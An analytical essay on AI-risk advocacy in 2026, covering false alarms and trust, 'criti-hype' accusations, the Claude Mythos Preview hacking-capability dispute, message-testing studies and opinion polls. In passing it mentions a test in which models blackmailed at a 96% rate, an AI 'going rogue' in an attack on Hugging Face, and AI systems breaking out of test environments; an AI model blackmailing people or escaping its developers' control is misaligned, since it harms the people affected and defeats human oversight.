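Trust was lower where false alarms were more common. The gap in trust between the top and bottom rows is a little under half a standard deviation. In PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" to people ignoring warnings. Among students who saw only the advice, a small cut in false alarms, from 64% to 60%, made no significant difference to their trust, decisions or willingness to follow the program.

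The bottom row shows a problem with treating trust as the goal. Those students trusted the forecasts as much as anyone did, although the program missed most of the freezing nights. A student who always followed its advice would have ended with nothing, compared with $15,000 at the 20% threshold. An advocate could likewise keep the public's trust by warning only about near-certainties, but would then give no warning before most disasters. However, Lim and colleagues cite research in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered people's trust in the weather service.

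Stating the probability worked better than raising the threshold. At the 20% threshold, students who also saw the chance of a freeze followed the advice more and made better decisions. Across all the groups, average trust rose from 2.49 to 2.74 when students saw the probability. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people also trusted tornado warnings more when the warnings included a probability.

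People also seem to forgive a false alarm if they can see why somebody raised it. LeClerc cites some support for this from a study of warning systems for drivers, along with hurricane data suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm is, the most common kind of answer described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed. But 35% described a warning that nobody had good reason to give, and a few said that forecasters had lied. An advocate whose alarm proves false would want people to see it as a reasonable warning, which probably means explaining afterwards what the evidence was.

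None of this applies directly to AI. One weather service issues thousands of tornado warnings, and people learn within the hour whether a tornado came. AI warnings come from campaigners, professors and chief executives who disagree with each other. If the public doesn't keep track of who said what, a careless speaker may make people trust more careful ones less.

### When is a warning false?

In October 2026, Pull The Plug, a British group that campaigns against AI companies, published *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an attack on the industry's warnings. Jones recalls years of talk about lost jobs, "unimaginable" risks and loss of control, and concludes that "None of that has come to pass". He compares these warnings to Bill Gates's forecast in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk's forecast fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars in ten.

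Gates and Musk made predictions with dates, and those dates have passed without the predictions coming true. The warning that AI could cause human extinction has no date and is usually about systems that nobody has built yet, so the fact that today's chatbots have not caused extinction does not count against it.

Some warnings do have a date and a probability. Evan Hubinger, who in 2023 called Bing's chatbot "aggressively misaligned" and now works at Anthropic, recently put the chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years at 10% or more. Suppose a speaker gives a probability *p* of disaster within *T* years, and the risk is the same every year. The chance of seeing no disaster in the first *t* years is then

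(1 − *p*)<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>.

Advocates put the most trust at risk when they make confident predictions about the near future. If the risk of disaster is 10% over ten years, there is a 97% chance that the first three years will pass without one. Three quiet years are therefore very weak evidence of who is right, as the space shuttle's early safe flights were. But if a speaker had announced a 90% chance of disaster within five years, the chance of three quiet years would be only 25% by that forecast, and listeners could fairly hold those years against the speaker.

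Extinction warnings also can't earn trust by coming true, because nobody would be left to see it. Any warning on record has either been proved wrong or is still unresolved. An advocate who never gives a date avoids being proved wrong but has no way to earn trust either. Advocates can address this by predicting smaller events that should come first, such as AI systems breaking out of test environments, and giving a date by which they expect them.

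The salting rule applies here too. If a precaution costs *C* and the disaster would cost *L*, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of the disaster, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*. Because extinction would be an enormous loss, even a small probability can justify an alarm, and most alarms justified this way will look false. But this argument can be stretched to justify almost any alarm. Some precautions, such as halting AI development worldwide, are also very expensive, and the rule ignores how each alarm reduces attention to the next.

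Stating a probability may help AI advocates less than it helped the road-salting program. A forecaster's "30%" is meaningful because it should freeze on about 30% of such nights. Hubinger's 10% has no comparable track record behind it. Jones's complaint about the industry's fondness for round numbers is fair here.

### Where "criti-hype" comes from

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularised the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. The essay is about criticism, including criticism by people outside the industry. Vice, introducing a podcast discussion of the essay, called criti-hype a "techno doomerism" that its own technology desk was often fond of. A journalist who accepts a company's boasts and adds that they are terrifying gives the company free publicity.

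Jones defines criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". By 2026 writers were mostly using the term to criticize AI companies. A wave of such articles followed an Anthropic researcher's public resignation that September, and they differ in how much of the danger they accept as real.

Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the charge in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks can be real, but argues that a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes.

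Warnings of doom could plausibly attract investors, but his own research gives some reason to doubt that they attract customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If warnings of doom helped sell office software, companies would probably use them in advertisements. Showing that the warnings attract investors would require comparing what investors pay before and after them.

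In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), published in *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Yet he also mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He believes the companies exploited old stories about intelligent machines and the public's habit of deferring to technologists. His complaint about deference is stronger than his account of where the story came from. Knowing how to train a language model does not make a person good at estimating the probability of extinction, and interviewers have often accepted such estimates without asking where they came from.

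Jones, of Pull The Plug, rejects "apocalyptic" predictions and says there is no evidence for the route to extinction that Hubinger describes. But Jones also calls the existential threat "very real, even if not dystopian or apocalyptic", and gives the example of a rogue AI building bioweapons. Jones argues that exaggeration makes people take such risks less seriously. The disagreement with Hubinger is therefore partly about how to describe the danger, since both are alarmed by it.

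### Does it matter who profits?

A roofer who says your roof leaks wants the job, but the roof may still be leaking. The sensible response is to check the ceiling or ask someone who doesn't repair roofs.

If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its product was dangerous, the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety, so people are wrong to treat "it's marketing" as a refutation.

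Many people who don't sell AI give similar warnings. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky want frontier AI development shut down, which would hurt the companies that do it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Independent speakers have interests too, including donations, book sales and their reputations, but none of these depends on AI sales.

The accusers can also have a commercial interest. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports an accusation by Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival and had himself warned of extinction from AI in 2023. His interest doesn't make the accusation false either, and in this case outsiders could check much of what Anthropic had claimed.

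### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for general release. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software, through a programme called Project Glasswing that included up to $100 million in free usage. It claimed the model was a major advance in finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

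Experts were immediately suspicious of Anthropic's report on Mythos. Marcus quotes one of them in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* as saying that it "smells overhyped" and objecting that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. The objection was reasonable, because when a dangerous model is withheld, outsiders can't confirm the danger unless someone independent gets to test it.

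The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

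In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI then combined public results from about fifteen tests, most of them about writing exploits. It estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. Some of those comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

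The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their average for 2025, but they had probably also spent far more on looking, and might have seen much the same rise if they had searched 3.6 times as hard with an older model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, received one report of a minor flaw and four false reports, and their leader saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities are not just "hype", but that nobody can yet say how much better it finds flaws on a fixed budget.

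The clearest exaggeration came from someone outside the company. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, told viewers in April about "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He retracts this in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, noting that iPhones are very hard to break into and that a model may find serious flaws but be unable to combine enough of them to get in. He still defends his wider message that AI had become a huge problem for computer security. His exaggeration fits Vinsel's original worry about critics better than the 2026 accusation against companies. His correction is a good example of how to handle an overstatement, because he says which sentence was wrong, why he believed it, and what he still thinks.

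VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 flaws reported by Anthropic by November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Attackers were known to have used two of the 442 that were listed in the public catalogue of software flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the count of fixes to a wider audience.

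The low number of fixes doesn't establish that this was a false alarm. It is partly due to how many reports the maintainers had to read, although some reports were wrong, and curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34. The count also seems incomplete, since by Wiblin's figures Mythos accounted for more than 217 fixes to the Firefox browser in April alone. Attackers can also use flaws that Anthropic never reported.

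A warning that works can also look false afterwards, because people act on it and the disaster doesn't happen. So few fixes were recorded that repairs only weakly explain why no disaster followed, but Anthropic's decision to restrict the model may have helped. The alarm did change how businesses find and repair flaws, and Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, reports that these changes are widespread though uneven.

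So Anthropic was right about exploits but may have overstated the improvement in finding flaws. That is too little exaggeration to support the charge of criti-hype. Tests of the model cannot show whether the announcement won Anthropic customers.

### Accusations and measurements

In September 2026, a feminist newsletter and a conservative website published similar accusations about AI alarm within a week of each other. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype". Welborn (2026), in *Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, reposted an editorial arguing that such a sudden panic "can't be organic".

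Neither shows that the public has lost trust in anyone. Tenbarge reports many messages from anxious readers, which suggests that the warnings frightened them, and people frightened by a warning usually believe at least some of it. The editorial infers an organised campaign from the speed of the panic, but news of a dramatic resignation can spread quickly without one. Jones writes that the public increasingly does not know what to believe, but cites no survey of trust. The two September articles don't establish a partisan divide either. If anything, their agreement suggests there isn't one, but two writers' views are weak evidence of what millions of voters think.

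A study of how warnings affect trust would first have to specify whom people are being asked about. Someone can trust Hinton and distrust Altman, and many advocates would welcome a poll showing that people trust AI companies less. The study would also have to compare people who heard the warnings with similar people who had not. To show that alarm divides the political parties, researchers would have to find that it increases disagreement between their supporters, who may have disagreed already.

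Two of the studies of AI messages partly address this question. Readers found Johanna Roniger's frightening article less credible, but the study measured this for only one article and within minutes of reading it. The conservatives in the Engagious focus groups who were unmoved by AI executives' warnings may have been discounting predictions from people with something to sell. Neither study followed up with participants after a warning had failed to come true, so neither tested whether false alarms reduce trust in later warnings.

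## Do warnings about jobs and children work better?

Advocates who warn about harms that have already happened can't be accused of raising a false alarm, and some campaigners now think such warnings are also more persuasive. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025), Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that warnings about jobs and children would do better. The four work at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. All four take the risk of extinction seriously, so their advice is about what to tell people, not about which danger is greatest.

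Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people want AI regulated but rank it below war, climate change and unemployment, so politicians can safely ignore it. They think extinction warnings can't make voters rank it higher, because people push away thoughts of death (the claim of terror management theory), underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that affect their own lives. They concede that nobody has tested these explanations on messages about AI.

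### Ranking eighteen messages

In October 2025, researchers tested messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 of similar length, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly selected messages, and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition.

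The simplest way to score such answers is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

Suppose ten people see the same four messages and choose like this:

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

In the real test, people saw each message about 3,500 times on average. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

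People had to favour one message over three others. Forcing that choice has an advantage over a rating scale, because it is closer to how people divide their attention.

### What a ranking leaves out

The scores in the table add up to zero because every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to finish below zero even if all of them work. If the four messages raised the share of people who sign a petition by 10, 9, 8 and 7 percentage points, the last would get the same score as it would if the effects were 10, 1, 0 and −5, even though it works in the first case and drives people away in the second. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to observe what people did and include a group that saw no message. Instead, they asked people to judge what would move them, which people are not very good at.

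A message can also score low even though a minority strongly favors it. If 30 people out of 100 pick a message as the most compelling and 60 pick it as the least, it scores −0.3, while a bland message that nobody picks as either scores zero. A campaign that needs volunteers might still do better with the first message.

Each theme was also represented by only three messages. One message sharply lowered the mental health score: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than how a message presents it, but here the wording of a single message could have changed the theme's score considerably.

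The therapist message also resembles language that casts AI as a villain. It describes an AI that seems helpful and then damages the user's sense of reality, though it doesn't accuse the AI of lying or meaning harm. Its failure is weak evidence against such language, since people may have found the story odd. Deception was not among the six themes, so the ranking doesn't show whether calling AI a liar would help advocates.

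The focus groups give another reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A warning about jobs may therefore persuade someone to take a course instead of writing to a legislator. In Britain, too, worry does not seem to lead reliably to action. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people worried about AI's economic effects. Yet warnings about jobs did only moderately well in a British trial that measured willingness to act.

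Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran that trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur on LessWrong, reports its scores on an index of willingness to act:

| Harm from AI | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

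This experiment is better evidence than the American ranking because the researchers assigned people at random and offered them a real petition for AI regulation, which over a quarter signed. Warnings about extinction did badly here too. But the most effective topic was one that Trippenbach and colleagues had not included, so jobs and children may only have done best among their six themes. Anger was also the only emotion that predicted action. This may be because people who are ready to act get angrier, but it is still a reason to doubt that fear alone is enough.

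The post also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. This is a poor comparison, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and the townspeople were facing a single project that they had a fair chance of stopping. Their success may owe as much to their belief that they could win as to the topic.

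The two works contradict each other on how opinion has changed. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, while the post says it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite Seismic's 2025 survey, though they may be relying on different questions. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither trend is a sound basis for advocates' strategy.

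Even good evidence about which message people prefer may not predict whether they will act when doing so takes money or effort. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) compared the most-cited climate messages in a large American study and found that several were persuasive, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

### Topic or concreteness?

Messages about jobs and children are easier to picture than messages about extinction. If that, rather than their subject, is why they do better, an advocate could keep talking about extinction but describe it more concretely.

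Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected opinion and policy even though it dealt with an existential threat. They explain that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If so, the subject did not put viewers off, because they could imagine it. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, another forum post, adds that ordinary people readily grasped the 3% chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032. That threat had a date and a mechanism that everyone understands, which most AI warnings lack.

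In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of making a risk concrete. Their system asks people about their lives and uses the answers to begin a story in which some risk affects them. Participants then continue the story for six or seven minutes, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause. In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut funding for medical training. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

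The table shows how much the personalised stories changed people's answers, in standard deviations. "Closeness" means how relevant and easy to imagine people found the risk.

| Subject | Compared with | Closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert-written story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite attacks | Expert-written story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
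| Satellite attacks | Unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

Making the risk concrete made it feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments. But compared with the expert-written stories, it changed attitudes to satellite security over three times as much as attitudes to science funding. So the subject matters even when the writing is equally personal. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Participants who knew little about science funding did change their attitudes, while those who knew more hardly did. The comparison between experiments is imperfect because the researchers also changed the attitude questions. One of the two questions on science funding asked how much science had benefited the participant, which doesn't directly measure views on policy.

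If familiarity is the explanation, concrete stories should help most with risks that people have not yet made up their minds about. They would then help more with loss of control than with job losses, which is the opposite of what the message rankings suggest. But neither experiment was about AI risk, and the researchers measured attitudes straight after the task.

Participants' comments also showed two ways that concrete warnings can fail. Some participants rejected a specific detail, such as the 14-month wait, or found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. Warnings about jobs had much the same problem in the American focus groups, because people who imagine losing their job think first about what they would do next.

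A description of extinction can be vivid without being lurid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* contrasts two ways of explaining the danger. To follow the first, readers have to see why it is risky to tell an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell. The second, which is much easier to follow, is that AI systems able to do human work could earn money and rent more computers until billions of copies were running.

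A concrete claim is also unpersuasive if it contradicts people's experience. Users in Engagious' focus groups were unmoved by the message that AI is making people dumber because they did not think it was happening to them. Most participants had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face, and many were horrified when they learned of it.

The rankings of 2025 may already be out of date for the same reason. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could end humanity, and his post spread further than earlier warnings. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the backlash against AI had until then centred on tangible concerns such as jobs and power bills. Fortune (2026) suggests that the Hugging Face attack helped, because it gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Widely shared posts don't necessarily mobilise people, and that autumn's polls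 are a better test of whether such warnings engage the public. But the spread of Coxon's post makes it hard to argue that people will always ignore a warning of extinction.

### Side roads

Some advocates have already changed course. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. By spring 2026, campaigners were paying attention to social video. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

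John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants them to work with people who are worried about their children or a local data centre. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First sees a common cause behind those worries, a small group of billionaires gaining unchecked power. He said people who talk about jobs may also "believe in Skynet".

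The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement of this kind. He expects a campaign that takes on every issue to drop existential risk when legislators start bargaining, and he thinks it could squander AI safety's two advantages, expert credibility and broad but vague public support for regulation. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate anyway, and that groups without organised supporters will be left out.

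Both predictions depend on which laws the warnings about jobs and children lead to. A worker who fears losing a job may want a retraining fund, which does nothing to stop an AI from escaping its developers' control. A parent may want chatbots to be tested before release or independently audited, and regulators could later extend those requirements to more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues hope this will happen but warn that a campaign might win only age limits or content warnings, and that these could pacify the public.

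The LessWrong post cites the UK's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father publicly blamed Instagram's algorithm. The resulting concern about children led to the Act, which gave a regulator broad and expandable powers over online platforms. One case doesn't show how often such concern leads to regulation, and the post calls the overlap with frontier AI its "least proven claim". In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab offers the climate movement as another model because it united scattered grievances into a global call for action. Campaigners against facial recognition and other AI harms had not done this by mid-2025.

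### Choosing messages by their effect

In his 2026 letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI education company, objects to organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He expects these organisations' campaigns to lead to bad laws, and compares them to the fear of nuclear power, which in his view kept countries burning dirtier fuels and led to millions of early deaths.

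His description of the research is fair in one respect. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab asked funders for $52,750 to find topics and wordings that increase people's intention to act, and promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". Years earlier, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the blog AI Panic, criticised similar surveys. According to a summary of her argument in Ben's Bites, campaigners found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

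Testing messages is not dishonest in itself. A clinic with two accurate leaflets should test which one persuades more people to get vaccinated. Advocates can reply that job losses and harm to children are real, as Ng agrees, and that coalitions normally bring together people with different reasons. A union and a fishing club can oppose the same factory without either deceiving anyone. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* urges campaigners to present AI as an issue in people's material lives, and such harms are the institute's main concern.

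Whether campaigners mislead people by leaving out their main concern depends on what those people are deciding. Suppose someone who chiefly fears extinction asks parents to support safety tests for chatbots. If the tests would protect children, the parents have a good reason to agree, whatever the campaigner's own motive. But suppose the parents also let the campaigner negotiate for them, and a legislator offers strict limits on the largest models in return for dropping the protections for children. The campaigner may want to accept a deal that the parents would reject, so the parents need to know the campaigner's priorities before they let the campaigner represent them.

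Campaigners also mislead people when they use a worry they know is exaggerated. Ng says the public thinks data centres harm the environment far more than they do, though his letter gives no figures. If he is right, campaigners who know this and still blame data centres for ruining the environment are deceiving people, however well the message polls. One useful check is whether campaigners would drop the argument if the harm turned out to be small, as a resident who opposes a data centre because of its water use would.

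Trippenbach and colleagues come closest to what Ng fears when they discuss Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his use of a chatbot. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so a story like his makes such deaths seem more common than they may be. They then recommend telling vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner can tell Raine's story honestly, but should also say how rare such deaths are, or that nobody knows how rare they are. Otherwise the story misleads people in the same way as quoting a 96% blackmail rate without explaining how the test was designed.

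Nate Soares thinks it is cowardly to offer lawmakers a lesser worry, even an accurate one, in place of the one you hold. But an advocate can start with the lesser worry and still state the greater one. The script that worked for Engagious opened with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and then raised the possibility of AI threatening humans on its own. Participants heard all of this before anyone asked them to support a law.

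## Has public fear changed AI policy?

Advocates who frighten the public and propose a remedy still need a government to adopt that remedy. By the end of September 2026, large majorities of Americans had told pollsters they worried about AI and wanted companies to meet safety standards. But in early December, the federal rules that advocates most wanted were still proposals.

### From a message to a law

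For a frightening message to produce a law through public opinion, four things have to happen. The message frightens people, the fear makes them support regulation, the issue gains salience (how high people rank it against other issues), and lawmakers respond. Each step loses people. Suppose a warning frightens 20 voters in every 100, a quarter of those come round to a law they had opposed, and a fifth of the converts let that law decide their vote. The number of votes at stake is

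100 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 1.

One vote in a hundred can matter in a close race but rarely matters otherwise. Lawmakers also hear the same warnings as the public and may act on them without waiting for voters.

The link from perceived risk to support for regulation has the most data behind it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices. Putting safety first had the largest effect, at 12 percentage points, about four times that of either other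 feature.

People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly and supported regulation more in general. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference to support for regulation. These results don't show that frightening people would increase their support, because Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals but only measured how risky each person already thought AI was. Someone who distrusts big companies may want them regulated and, for the same reason, think their products are dangerous. A generally cautious person may dislike both AI and deregulation. Either would produce the same correlation even if making people more afraid didn't change their politics. This part of the design therefore doesn't support Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that risk perceptions "shape" preferences.

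Experiments that change the beliefs of randomly chosen participants, such as the one by Brodeur and colleagues on AI's environmental costs, suggest the effect is real but small.

Politics played a bigger role in another survey. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. They found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought existing policy was adequate, and on which parties they favoured. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each arrow marks one answer that helps predict another. The arrows don't establish causes, partly because the researchers ruled some out in advance, such as any arrow from a person's views on AI to how that person votes. But the finding about adequacy makes sense, because a frightened person who thinks the law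 already deals with the danger has no reason to ask for another law.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than other respondents did. Legislators mostly come from that group, which could weaken the effect of public fear on policy.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called their safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers carried on because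 they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his shares to leave.

Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. In that reply he gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said that current risks were low. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) includes this qualification in its first lines but not in its headline.

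Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On 9 September Axios published Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and CBS News put Hubinger's estimate in a headline. The same day Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, on the grounds that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity.

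Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay that called on American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. President Trump pushed back because he feared China would gain an advantage.

Coxon's warning was probably the most widely heard about AI that year, but it said little about the character of the machines. He wrote that future systems would be able to "hack anything" and acquire power, which is alarming and presents AI as an agent, but he accused his employers of behaving badly, not the AI. We can therefore learn little from his warning about the effects of calling AI a liar, though it gives some idea of how far a frightening message can spread without that accusation.

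### What the polls measured

Pollsters began surveying the public within days. Politico's poll produced the much-repeated figure that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the details. The other main polls were Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and one by the AP-NORC research centre, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The table shortens the questions.

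| Poll | Date in September 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Released on 30 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% little or not at all |
| Quinnipiac | Released on 30 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
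| AP-NORC | 24–28 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | Which party would handle AI better? | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |

Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% are compatible because the polls asked different questions. Politico asked how large the risk is, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned people are, and a person can be concerned about a small risk of something terrible. Neither figure shows that most Americans are "terrified", the word used in Landymore's headline. Politico's 63% includes the 26% of respondents who called the risk moderate.

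Support for a pause depends heavily on the choices people are given. When Politico offered two positions, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over full speed probably just want a slower pace. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, similarly concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

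CBS also found that most people worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Advocates who talk only about treacherous AI are emphasizing the danger that fewer people chose.

Concern about AI is common in both parties, though more so among Democrats. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. They differed more on a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

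None of this shows that the September warnings changed anyone's mind. That would require answers to the same question from before and after the warnings. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said more harm, which the pollsters call little changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly at 63% in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. That comparison is rough, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave one of the three main answers. Without the unsure respondents, the share was 75% in February and 65% in September. I would not read that as a fall in concern, since people without a firm view may pick "about right" when they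 have to choose, but it isn't evidence of a jump either.

Worry about AI was growing well before September. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In that month, 59% already wanted strict regulation. Gallup asked the same question in 2025 and 2026 and found that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% to 79%.

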